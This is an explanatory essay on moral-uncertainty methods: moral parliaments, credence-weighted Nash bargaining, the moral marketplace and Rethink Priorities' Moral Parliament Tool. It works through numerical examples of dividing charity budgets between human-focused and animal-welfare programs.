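A vote that ignores stakes can permit grave harm. A participant in the LessWrong thread imagined an agent with only one decision to make. Option A is slightly better than option B on the somewhat more probable of two theories, but vastly worse on the other. The delegates have no other decisions on which to trade votes, so A wins. Approval voting has a similar weakness. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an option that 50% of voters find merely okay beats one that 45% consider by far the best.

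Trading votes can help when the parliament has several decisions to make. Suppose a charity's parliament has 60 human-centric delegates and 40 animal-inclusive ones. The charity can supply a food program with eggs from caged hens or with slightly more expensive lentils, and it can give a small grant to malaria nets or to a hen sanctuary. The table, adapted from a case in the thread, shows what each party gains by getting its way, measured on its own scale.

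| Decision | Human-centric choice | Gain | Animal-inclusive choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food program | Eggs | 1 | Lentils | 2 |
| Small grant | Nets | 2 | Sanctuary | 1 |

If the delegates expect a lottery on each decision and make no deal, the human-centric party can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8, and the animal-inclusive party 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. Each party gets 2 if everyone votes for lentils and nets, so they make the trade and the charity does not buy the eggs. If they knew that the majority would win, the human-centric party could get 3 by outvoting the others on both decisions and would have no reason to trade.

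According to Newberry and Ord, this is how a parliament responds to stakes without becoming fanatical. A party can concentrate its influence on the issues it cares about most, but it cannot gain influence overall by treating more issues as important. The same limit means a small party can lose even on the issue it cares about most. If the charity had 95 human-centric delegates and five animal-inclusive ones, the lottery would be worth 2.85 to the larger party. That party would refuse the trade, and the charity would buy the eggs however badly the hens suffered.

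Participants in the thread suggested ways to give small parties more to bargain with. Delegates could agree on a policy before they knew which decisions would come up, much like Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements. Or the agent could add dummy motions that the delegates believed were real. But trading also lets delegates threaten to vote against something important to extract concessions in exchange for their votes, a worry attributed in the thread to Eliezer Yudkowsky. And when several deals would benefit everyone, working out which one the delegates would choose requires a theory of bargaining.

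### Counting views as parties

The share of seats that goes to animal-inclusive views can depend on how finely the agent divides the views. If every view gets the same number of seats, one human-centric view and one animal-inclusive view each get half. Splitting the animal-inclusive view into separate views about hens, shrimp and insects would raise the animal-inclusive share to three-quarters, even though the agent is no more confident than before that animals matter.

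Giving out seats by credence avoids this. A credence of 0.5 in the animal-inclusive view might be split into 0.2 for hens, 0.2 for shrimp and 0.1 for insects, which still adds up to 50 seats. But this works only if the agent takes the credence for each new view from the animal-inclusive total. If someone thinks of insects for the first time and gives them a credence of 0.1, taken partly from the human-centric view, the animal-inclusive views gain seats at its expense.

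My Favorite Theory is especially sensitive to how the agent counts views. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is the favorite theory, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. In a parliament of 100, delegates can vote as individuals, so the 90 utilitarians have the same power whether they form one party or ten, as long as they agree on how to vote.

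Views can agree on a choice for different reasons. In another case from Rethink Priorities, a village can clear a forest to feed its people, but the monkeys that live there would then starve. The agent has a credence of 0.4 in a view that would save the monkeys because justice requires a minimum level of welfare for every individual. Two other views, with credences of 0.3 each, favor clearing the forest. One gives human welfare much more weight, while the other counts monkeys and humans equally but aims for the greatest total welfare. Under My Favorite Theory, the agent would save the monkeys, but under plurality voting, the agent would clear the forest by 60 votes to 40.

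Dividing the animal-inclusive view into hen, shrimp and insect views can change the result even if the total number of seats stays the same, because each view favors a different program. Shrimp welfare ties with nets if all 50 animal-inclusive delegates vote for it, but nets win 50 to 20 if those delegates split 20, 20 and 10 among hens, shrimp and insects. In a real lottery, the split would leave the chance that some animal program wins at 50%, but it would lower the chance for shrimp from 50% to 20%.

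### The agenda and decisions over time

The order of votes can determine the result. Suppose a third of the delegates rank nets first, then hens, then shrimp. Another third rank hens first, then shrimp, then nets, and the rest rank shrimp first, then nets, then hens. Nets beat hens, hens beat shrimp and shrimp beat nets, each by two to one. If the parliament votes on two programs and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the program that enters last always wins, so the rule for setting the agenda, which Bostrom left open, would determine how the donor spends the money.

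No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, by which a voting system that doesn't use chance must make one voter a dictator if it always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives. They add that systems that use chance also have significant problems.

The Borda count is sensitive to the list of options. Removing shrimp welfare from the three-view example makes nets and hens tie, as it did under variance normalization. Listing one option as two can also change the result. MacAskill and colleagues describe a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone either diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person or pushes a man in front of it. With their credences, the Borda count favors diverting the train. But if the agent can divert it by moving the switch left or right, and lists these as separate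 options, the count favors doing nothing. They solve this as they do for variance normalization, by giving each option a share of the possibilities and dividing that share when the option is split.

Deciding each issue separately can leave every party worse off. Suppose three equal parties vote on three motions. Each motion is worth 1 to two of the parties and −3 to the third, with a different party losing each time. All three motions pass by two to one, so every party ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If the delegates had considered the motions together, they would have seen that rejecting all three would leave every party with 0.

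Newberry and Ord accept that this creates a dilemma. Bundling more decisions together reduces the problem, and deciding everything at once would eliminate it. But a parliament that settled every choice in a person's life in one session would give little practical guidance. They recommend using the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options, and point out that other approaches to moral uncertainty also start from a given decision. For a donor, this could mean voting on a year's grants together, which leaves room for trades.

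Newberry and Ord also argue that some inconsistency is almost unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism, citing Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to factual uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. This is a reason to tolerate some inconsistency, but it doesn't show that a parliament's particular inconsistencies are acceptable. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that such problems push people toward maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Gustafsson shows that My Favorite Theory and the Borda count can also recommend sequences of choices that are worse in expectation on every theory.

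A parliament that meets repeatedly also has to protect its members from exclusion. Participants in the thread discussed the possibility of a majority voting to hand all future decisions to a body that excluded the minority. For example, a donor's human-centric delegates could put the whole fortune into an irrevocable trust for malaria nets. If the delegates expect lotteries, each party has a reason to agree in advance not to support such motions. But one participant thought some would refuse to agree if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first.

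## Moral parliaments that decide by bargaining

When several deals would benefit every party, a parliament needs a rule for choosing one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's rule to moral theories and gives more bargaining power to theories in which the agent has more credence.

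### The credence-weighted Nash solution

The agent chooses the option A with the largest value of

N(A) = Πᵢ (CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ)^C(Tᵢ)

As in the formula for MEC, CWᵢ(A) is choiceworthiness and C(Tᵢ) is credence. The new term dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point on theory Tᵢ, and Π is the product over all the theories. An option is eligible only if every party likes it at least as much as the disagreement point.

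Multiplying the parties' gains favors even deals. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, two equal parties can choose a deal in which each gains 4 or one in which they gain 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the even deal.

Nash proved that his original rule, without credences, is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one party's values does not change the outcome.
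- No available alternative is better for one party and worse for none.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties did not choose does not change their choice.

The credence-weighted version gives up the third condition, since a theory with more credence should do better.

The first condition, scale invariance, blocks swamping. Multiplying every value on the shrimp-inclusive view by 1,000 also multiplies that party's gain from each option by 1,000. Because the credence in the view is 0.2, N rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4, for every option, so the ranking stays the same. MEC adds values instead of multiplying them, so the same change would make the view count for 1,000 times as much.

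### The bargained result of the three-view example

Suppose the donor spends nothing if the parties fail to agree, which is worth 0 on all three views. If n, h and s are the fractions of the budget that go to nets, hens and shrimp, the donor maximizes

n^0.5 × (n + 100h)^0.3 × (n + 100h + 5,000s)^0.2

Call the second bracket S₂ and the third S₃. At the maximum, a little more money has to raise the product by the same proportion whichever program receives it. Returns are constant, so a budget 1% larger would raise the product by 1%. This gives three equations:

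- Shrimp: 1,000/S₃ = 1, so S₃ = 1,000
- Hens: 30/S₂ + 20/S₃ = 1, so S₂ ≈ 30.6
- Nets: 0.5/n + 0.3/S₂ + 0.2/S₃ = 1, so n ≈ 0.505

Nets therefore get about 50.5% of the budget, hens (h) 30.1% and shrimp (s) 19.4%, close to the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Shrimp get slightly less than 20% because the shrimp-inclusive party also values the money that goes to hens, while the human-centric party values only nets.

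If a dollar for shrimp were worth 5,000,000 on the shrimp-inclusive view instead of 5,000, the shares would be 50.5%, 29.5% and 20.0%, each within one percentage point of its earlier value. They change at all only because the view's values for nets and hens stay the same, so the shrimp-inclusive party gets relatively less out of the hen campaigns. If all its values rose a thousandfold, the shares would not change.

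### Choosing the disagreement point

Moral theories do not really negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing a disagreement point that makes the whole method give satisfactory results. They consider several candidates:

- The "anti-utopia" point gives each party the worst outcome available by its own standards, even if no single option is that bad for everyone.
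- The "random dictator" point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of making the decision equals the agent's credence in it.
- An external default could be doing nothing, or doing whatever the agent would prefer for nonmoral reasons.

In the three-view example, the choice can matter more than the credences do.

| Disagreement point | Nets | Hens | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 50.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
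| Anti-utopia, with the original three programs | 50.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| Anti-utopia, with a harmful program added | 0% | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Random dictator | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Everything goes to nets | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The third row adds the program from the variance example that is worth −5 per dollar on every view. Nobody would fund it, but it lowers the disagreement point to −5 for each party. The human-centric party then gains 5 even if nets get nothing, and only 6 if nets get everything. Money for nets therefore raises the product of the parties' gains very little, and the whole budget goes to animals.

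Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with a grantmaker who receives a fourth application, to inject rats with random chemicals in search of a migraine treatment. This application should not affect the choice among the other three. They propose excluding any option that is worse than another for some party and better for none, then finding each party's worst outcome among the remaining options. Variance normalization can use the same remedy, so they consider the two methods about equal on this problem.

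In the last row, the donor would give everything to nets out of habit. Any other division would leave the human-centric party worse off, so that party vetoes it. If the donor habitually funded shrimp instead, the shrimp-inclusive party would have the same veto, despite its credence of only 0.2.

In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves also points out that if the agent has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, the party representing that theory always gains zero, which makes the product of the parties' gains zero too. The rule then gives almost no guidance. The agent could leave such a theory out, as variance normalization does.

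### Fanaticism

Scale invariance stops a party from gaining power by claiming higher stakes, but a theory with very little credence can still win if the disagreement point favors it. Suppose a donor has 99% credence in a human-centric view and 1% in a view that puts insects first. Nets are worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, while an insect program is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If failing to agree is worth −100 on the human-centric view and 0 on the other, the Nash solution gives the whole budget to insects, because the human-centric party would lose so much without a deal that it has almost no bargaining power.

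Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is less vulnerable to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), but not immune to it. They also doubt that anyone has shown fanaticism to be a mistake.

Their own example of fanaticism is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. Bargaining would not necessarily restrain her. In their model, each theory's expected values already account for doubts about facts before the bargaining begins. If Heiyau is certain that every sentient creature's welfare counts equally, her parliament has only one party, which could still give nearly all her time and money to insects.

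### Bargaining over choices singly or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence evenly between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table gives the value of each combination of choices, with the utilitarian figure first.

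| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the parties bargain over each decision separately, starting from the anti-utopia point, the solution is to flip a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average to each party. If they bargain over both decisions together, they agree to let two die and to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each. The trade between lentils and malaria nets in the charity example also depends on bargaining over both decisions together.

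Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Ideally, one would bargain over every decision in a lifetime at once, but nobody can do that, and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary. MEC avoids the problem as long as every theory allows the decisions to be evaluated separately.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together, but she doesn't have to include the rest of her life because she can't settle it in advance. This rule is less arbitrary, but it makes the right choice depend on planning ability. Two donors with the same money and credences could reach different answers because one can plan further ahead.

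### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

Their other main objection concerns splitting a budget. Many people torn between a poverty program and an animal program want to fund both. The Nash solution allows this even when returns are constant. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm rises more slowly as a gain gets larger, the method disfavors leaving any theory with very little.

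However, when returns are constant, dividing the money 60–40 is no better under the Nash solution than tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their money would be just as happy with the coin. Greaves adds that people are similarly inclined to hedge when they are unsure about facts, and the Nash approach doesn't recommend hedging in those cases.

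In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of MEC, mainly because of the coin toss and the problem of small worlds. In the paper they published in 2024, they softened this verdict, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, to say that bargaining is neither obviously better than MEC nor clearly worse.

### Starting each view with its own share

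Kaczmarek and colleagues started from the intuition that a donor should divide money in proportion to their credence in each moral theory, and found that existing approaches to moral uncertainty rarely recommend this. When returns are constant, MEC and My Favorite Theory both recommend giving everything to one program. MEC would divide the money proportionally only by coincidence, for example if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

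The credence-weighted Nash solution comes closer, but it yields proportional shares only under certain conditions. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse, valuing a fraction x of the budget at √x, while the other theory values its share in direct proportion to its size. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, health gets only about half of the money. The health party accepts less than 60% to avoid the risk of losing the lottery and getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because of its attitude to risk.

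Lloyd's solution is to treat each theory as the owner of a share of the budget equal to the agent's credence in it. The owners can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. Plant (2022) proposed a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*, which he called internal bargaining and linked to worldview diversification. Lloyd, Plant and Kaczmarek then developed the approach under the name "moral marketplace".

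In the marketplace, the disagreement point is the outcome in which each party spends its own share on what its theory recommends. The parties depart from it only if they all agree. Because the credences already determine each party's share, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the original Nash rule, without exponents. In the three-view example, the parties start with 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget. Any division that made one better off would make another worse off, so they keep their shares, and the result is the same as with three buckets.

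This also answers the charge that the starting point is arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose a disagreement point by its results, whereas in the marketplace it comes from the idea of ownership. But that idea doesn't explain why credence should determine how much each theory owns. Anyone who doubts that money should be allocated according to credence will think the marketplace assumes that it should.

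### Which trades follow

Parties trade when their projects conflict or when a compromise suits them all. Suppose the three-view donor finds a fourth program worth 70% as much to each party as that party's favorite: 0.7 per dollar on the human-centric view, 70 on the hen-inclusive view and 3,500 on the shrimp-inclusive view. If each party instead funds its own favorite, the budget is worth 0.5, 30.5 and 1,030.5 per dollar to them, respectively. All three do better with the fourth program, and it gets the whole budget under the Nash rule.

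Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example of conflict. A donor is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people. The utilitarian party would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist party contraception, and the two would cancel out. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money for fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the values are:

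- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Spending their own shares separately leaves both parties with 0. If they put everything into nets, each gets 3, which is the Nash solution.

Plant warns that a much stronger party may refuse such a deal and outspend the other. At 70% credence, for instance, the utilitarian party would get 4 without a deal, so it would turn down the 3 from nets. Both parties would still gain from a partial deal that spends about two-thirds of the money on nets and the rest on fertility treatment.

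Lloyd extends the trades to careers and future decisions. One party might give up its share of the donor's working hours in exchange for the other's share of the donations. Parties can also trade influence over present spending for influence over future spending, much as delegates trade votes.

New evidence can change these contracts. Lloyd argues that the agent should follow the terms the parties would have reached if the agent had always had its current evidence and credences. Otherwise, a theory the agent has since rejected could keep its influence. Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements, by contrast, bind the parties to terms they would have accepted in ignorance.

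Lloyd also replaces the Nash rule, which requires every theory to treat risk as expected utility theory does. He considers only deals that all parties could accept and that cannot be improved for one party without hurting another. He scores each deal for each party by the fraction of these deals that the party likes no better than that one, then selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. This method needs only each party's ranking of the deals, so it can include theories that are especially cautious about bad outcomes.

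Parties might also block research into which theory is right. Plant suggests that a party would oppose any study likely to reduce the agent's credence in its theory. Lloyd replies that each party is certain of its own theory and so expects the research to support it. In his example, each of two parties values a compromise at 900 and getting its own way at 1,000, so both would give up as much as 100 in value for an infallible answer. The reply is weaker for ordinary research, which can give the wrong answer.

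### Threats between views

Ownership could also let one view hold another hostage. A donor might have $100 and equal credence in a human-centric and a hen-inclusive view, and give each view's party $50 to start. Each party values its own favorite program at 1 per dollar and the other's at nothing, so neither has a reason to trade.

Suppose the human-centric party threatens to spend its $50 on subsidies for eggs from caged hens. The subsidies are worth nothing to it, but on the hen-inclusive view they do 3 units of harm per dollar. If the threat counted as the disagreement point, it would be worth 0 to the human-centric party and 50 − 150 = −100 to the other. The Nash solution would then be to spend all $100 on nets. Both parties would gain 100, for a product of 10,000, compared with 50 × 150 = 7,500 for an even split.

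The marketplace rules this out, because the disagreement point is what each theory actually recommends, and neither recommends the subsidies. Bluffing therefore gains nothing.

Sincere conflict is harder to handle. If the human-centric view really ranked the subsidies a little above nets, at 1.1 per dollar, it would recommend them. The disagreement point would then be worth 55 to the human-centric party and −100 to the hen-inclusive party, which would again give up its whole $50 to prevent the subsidies. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* proposes a ban on blackmail, which would have to specify whether it covers such a case. A donor could instead forbid each party to use its share to harm what another values, but that would also forbid much of what the utilitarian and anti-natalist parties want to do.

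### Choices that cannot be divided

Some decisions, such as whether to push someone in front of a runaway train, can't be split the way a budget can. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery like the one in proportional chances voting, and the parties can make contracts before the draw. If no deal is possible, someone with 10% credence that they should kill one person to save two would have a 10% chance of doing it.

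Some people find this unacceptable, and the authors disagree about it, so they offer a second version with an imaginary lottery, as in Bostrom's parliament. This version avoids the random killing, but the minority again gets nothing if no deal is possible.

Lloyd keeps the lottery and holds a separate draw for each indivisible unit of a resource. With many small units, the results approach proportional shares. Plant relies more on trades over time, because a stronger party that always overruled a weaker one would lose the weaker party's cooperation on other decisions. Neither solution helps with a large, one-off choice.

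### Whether bargaining ignores too much

Scale invariance also leads to an objection that Lloyd considers. Suppose an agent moves credence from one theory to another that ranks everything the same way but says 100 times as much is at stake. MEC would respond to the change, but the property rights approach would not.

Lloyd replies that nobody can compare the size of values across theories. He rejects MacAskill and colleagues' claim that human-only and animal-inclusive utilitarianism agree about humans, because only the human-only theory always forbids treating a person badly to benefit animals. He thinks one could just as well conclude that the animal-inclusive theory gives each human less weight.

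Lloyd also compares a theory that aims for the greatest total happiness with one that aims for the greatest average happiness. Suppose the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness falls by half. If a unit of total happiness matters as much on the first theory as a unit of average happiness on the second, 12 billion times as much is at stake on the first. He finds this implausible, and any other fixed exchange rate gives implausible results in some other case. The example is good evidence that some theories are incomparable, but it does not show that two theories are incomparable when they differ only about which animals count.

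Another defense is that moral doubt should be treated differently from factual doubt. Lloyd observes that repeated bets on dice average out over time, whereas a mistaken moral theory is mistaken every time the agent relies on it. Plant contrasts two gambles. In one, a person gives up saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the other, the person gives up saving the life to convert someone to a religion that counts the conversion as equal to saving a billion lives but has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. MEC treats the two gambles alike, but only the second seems like a mistake to Plant.

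Neither argument separates moral doubt from factual doubt. If shrimp are not sentient, every grant for shrimp fails for the same reason, so those bets do not average out either. Whether a religion's claims about souls are true is also at least partly a question of fact. The arguments would therefore support giving "shrimp are not sentient" its own share of the budget, even though expected value is the standard method for handling that kind of doubt.

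## How the Moral Parliament Tool's results shift between animals and humans

These methods can be worked by hand for three views and three programs, but not for many more. In July 2024, Rethink Priorities released a web tool that does the arithmetic. *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) presents it as a model of how to divide money under moral uncertainty. The user chooses some projects, fills a parliament with delegates for various worldviews, and picks a method for combining their judgments. By changing one of these at a time, the user can tell which differences in the results come from the inputs and which come from the method.

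### How the tool works

A worldview in the tool is a list of numbers for how much different things matter, with 0 for no importance and 1 for full importance. Rethink Priorities groups them under five headings:

- Beneficiaries: humans and various kinds of animals
- Population: individuals who are alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the future
- Type of effect: creating good things or preventing bad ones
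- Type of value: pleasure and pain, flourishing, or justice
- Risk: how willing the worldview is to accept long shots or possible harm

The Moral Parliament Tool's Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to animals, values justice but not pleasure, and is highly averse to risk. Hedonistic consequentialism weights each kind of animal by its capacity for pleasure and pain. Welfarist consequentialism also values flourishing, and it gives animals much less weight because Rethink Priorities assumes that they cannot flourish in the relevant sense.

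The tool comes with 19 invented projects. Each has a scale, which is the amount of good it would probably do if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. The tool then reduces the scale according to what the worldview values. Suppose a project has a scale of 1,000, with 90% of the benefits going to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. It scores 900 under a worldview that counts only humans, and 950 under one that gives birds and mammals a weight of 0.5. The tool makes a similar adjustment under each of the other headings and multiplies the adjustments together. For risk, it uses the probabilities that the project will do nothing, do far more than expected, or backfire.

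Rethink Priorities chose default scales that made the worldviews rank the projects in an intuitive order. The default rankings are therefore not evidence of which projects are best, but they are still useful for comparing methods.

The user can choose among eight methods. Six have come up already: maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), My Favorite Theory, approval voting, ranked choice voting, the Borda count and Nash bargaining. The others are the moral marketplace, in which each worldview's delegates spend their share of the budget without making deals, and maximin, which chooses the allocation whose lowest score under any worldview is highest. In approval voting, delegates approve every allocation that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. The Borda count and ranked choice voting each select a single project, while the other methods can divide the budget. According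 to Rethink Priorities, Nash bargaining rarely finds a deal that improves on the marketplace.

By default, the value of a project grows with the square root of the money it receives. If s₁ to sₙ are the projects' scores on a worldview and x₁ to xₙ are their shares of the budget, the whole allocation is worth

s₁√x₁ + s₂√x₂ + … + sₙ√xₙ

This sum is largest when each project's share is proportional to the square of its score. A project with twice the score of another gets four times the money, and even a weak project gets some. So My Favorite Theory usually funds several projects in the tool, although it follows only one worldview.

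Returns that diminish this way do little to prevent swamping. In the three-view example, the expected values of nets, hens and shrimp under MEC are 1, 50 and 1,000, and their squares are 1, 2,500 and 1,000,000. Shrimp welfare would get 99.75% of the budget, hens 0.25%, and nets about 0.0001%.

### A parliament of effective altruists

In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities modeled the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey in which 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians, who value reducing suffering but not increasing pleasure. An egalitarian party with many seats represented people in the movement who focus mainly on animals. The parliament considered three projects for people alive today, three for animals, and three for reducing global catastrophic risks.

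| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Strongly favors catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Something for every cause, but little for standard global health projects |
| Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

The delegates and projects were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the methods. The square-root formula explains some of the spreading, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern with constant returns.

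Changing an input can affect the results as much as changing the method. The Cassandra Fund, a catastrophic-risk project, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival in the hope of getting safety laws passed. In a parliament with equal seats for all worldviews, it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied its scale by ten, MEC and Nash bargaining both favored it, but approval voting did not. The scale invariance of Nash bargaining made no difference here because only one project's value rose, which made that project more attractive relative to the others under many worldviews. It did not become more attractive under a worldview that counts only people alive today, because the larger scale came from future generations.

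### Chickens, fish, shrimp and insects

Rethink Priorities later adapted the tool to narrower questions. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Resources across Farmed Animal Recipients* is for a funder who has already decided to help farmed animals and has to choose among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Its worldviews differ in risk aversion and in which of two sets of moral weights they use. One set is Rethink Priorities' mean welfare ranges, and the other relies only on neurophysiological evidence, such as neuron counts. The table multiplies each weight by the number of animals that a top charity reaches per $1 million.

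| Animal | Reached per $1 million | Rethink weight | Reached × weight | Neuro weight | Reached × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 0.46 | 23 million | 0.037 | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 0.34 | 1.7 million | 0.00084 | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 300 million | 0.00088 | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 0.2 | 200 million | 0.00057 | 570,000 |

A million dollars reaches 30 times as many shrimp as chickens. Ignoring risk, shrimp therefore come out ahead if a shrimp has more than a thirtieth (about 3.3%) of a chicken's moral weight. A shrimp has 43% of a chicken's moral weight in Rethink's set and 2.4% in the neurophysiological set, so shrimp come out ahead under the first set and chickens under the second.

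The tool then allows for the chance that a project helps no animals, the expected number, or ten times that number. The chance of helping none includes doubt about sentience. If insects have a 35% chance of being sentient, an insect project has a 65% chance of doing no good even if it goes as planned. This favors chickens, which are more likely to be sentient and whose projects are better tested. Shrimp and insects still come out far ahead with Rethink's weights, even when the worldview is strongly averse to risk, but chickens come out far ahead with the neurophysiological weights at every level of risk aversion. The worldviews therefore disagree mostly because they use different moral weights.

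Rethink Priorities gave each worldview the same number of delegates and tried several methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Marketplace | Money for all four kinds of animals |
| Nash bargaining | The fish money moves to chickens, shrimp and insects |
| Approval voting | Similar to Nash bargaining |
| Maximin | Everything to chickens |
| Borda count and ranked choice voting | Everything to shrimp |

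Maximin probably picks chickens because the neurophysiological weights are lower for every animal. A worldview that uses those weights therefore gives every allocation its lowest score, so maximin picks the allocation that worldview recommends. Shrimp win the Borda count because they rank high under both sets of weights. By the figures in the first table, they rank first with Rethink's weights and second with the neurophysiological ones, while chickens rank third and first respectively. With half the delegates on each side, the Borda scores are 2 for shrimp, 1 for chickens, 0 for insects and −3 for fish.

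The inputs are less certain than they appear in the tables. Rethink's weights in this exercise are means conditional on the animals being sentient, whereas the figures given earlier, 0.332 for chickens, 0.031 for shrimp and 0.013 for black soldier flies, are medians adjusted for the chance that they are not. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy describes how Rethink Priorities simulated a range of possible values for each of eighteen kinds of organism. When some of those values are very high, they pull the mean above the median. If the funder used the medians, shrimp would score 46.5 million, chickens 16.6 million and insects 13 million, so insects would fall behind chickens.

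Estimates of how many animals a dollar reaches matter just as much. Animal Charity Evaluators' figures imply about 900 shrimp per hen instead of 30. Shrimp would then lead by a factor of about 20 even with the neurophysiological weights, before any discount for risk. The exercise also counts only how many animals a project affects, so a hen that spends a year outside a cage and a shrimp that dies more quickly each count as one animal. With Rethink's weights, shrimp score 13 times as high as chickens, but they would lose that lead if each shrimp benefited less than a thirteenth as much as each chicken.

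### Swamping inside the animal bucket

In the three-view example, shrimp swamped hens once the donor merged the two animal views into one bucket. The same could happen with the more realistic numbers in the species exercise. If a funder gives equal credence to the two sets of weights and applies MEC within the animal bucket, shrimp score about 151 million on average, insects 100 million, chickens 12 million and fish less than 1 million. Under the square-root formula, leaving out risk and sentience, shrimp get 69% of the bucket, insects 31% and chickens about 0.5%.

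If the funder were certain of Rethink's weights, chickens would get 0.4%. Half of the funder's credence favors chickens, yet it adds only 0.1 percentage points to their share because the neurophysiological weights are much smaller. The marketplace avoids this by giving each set of weights a separate budget.

It isn't clear that a set of weights should have its own money, though. The two sets differ largely in which features of an animal they take to indicate how intense its experiences can be. If that is a factual question, the standard approach is to average over the possible answers, which sends the money to shrimp and insects. The exercise treats doubt about sentience this way, as a risk that a project will achieve nothing, but it gives each set of weights its own delegates. A funder who thinks intensity is partly a matter of moral judgment has a better reason to give each set a share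 of the money.

Splitting the bucket by species moves the swamping problem into the smaller buckets. *The scale of animal agriculture* estimates that 1.5 trillion farmed brine shrimp nauplii are alive at any time and 540 trillion are killed each year. Nauplii are newly hatched larvae, which fish and shrimp farms use as feed. In a bucket for shrimp and similar animals, they could swamp the adult shrimp that current programs help. The funder could create another bucket for nauplii, but would then need a credence for it and a rule for when to stop splitting.

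### Adding farmed animals to GiveWell's comparisons

GiveWell compares charities with very different benefits by using moral weights for deaths at each age, extra income and illness. It gives no weight to effects on animals. Rethink Priorities built a parliament to see what would happen if it did. There are four charities in the exercise:

- MiracleFeet, which corrects clubfoot in children
- A program that gives children seasonal drugs to prevent malaria
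- A program that makes contraception more widely available
- Heifer International, which gives farm animals and training to poor families

Heifer International is not one of GiveWell's recommended charities. Rethink Priorities included it because it directly affects farmed animals, and used an outside estimate of its cost-effectiveness.

GiveWell measures benefits in years of doubled consumption for one person. Preventing the death of a child aged five to nine, the most heavily weighted age group, is worth 134 of these years. Preventing the loss of one healthy year to illness or disability is worth 2.3. The weights for deaths already combine several views: 60% is based on donors' responses, 30% on years of life lost, and 10% on one person's 2018 weights, which stand in for those of GiveWell's staff.

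Rethink Priorities added four worldviews to GiveWell's own. One weights each death by the years of life lost, one values extra income ten times as much as GiveWell does, and one values the prevention of disability five times as much. The fourth gives weight to farmed animals, based on Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. The table shows each charity's score for a $5 million investment.

| Worldview | MiracleFeet | Malaria drugs | Heifer | Contraception |
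|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 | 454 |
| Years of life lost | 1,299 | 1,387 | 826 | 473 |
| Income-focused | 3,633 | 3,050 | 8,183 | 1,086 |
| Disability-focused | 5,455 | 1,106 | 826 | 1,590 |
| Farmed animal | 1,169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |

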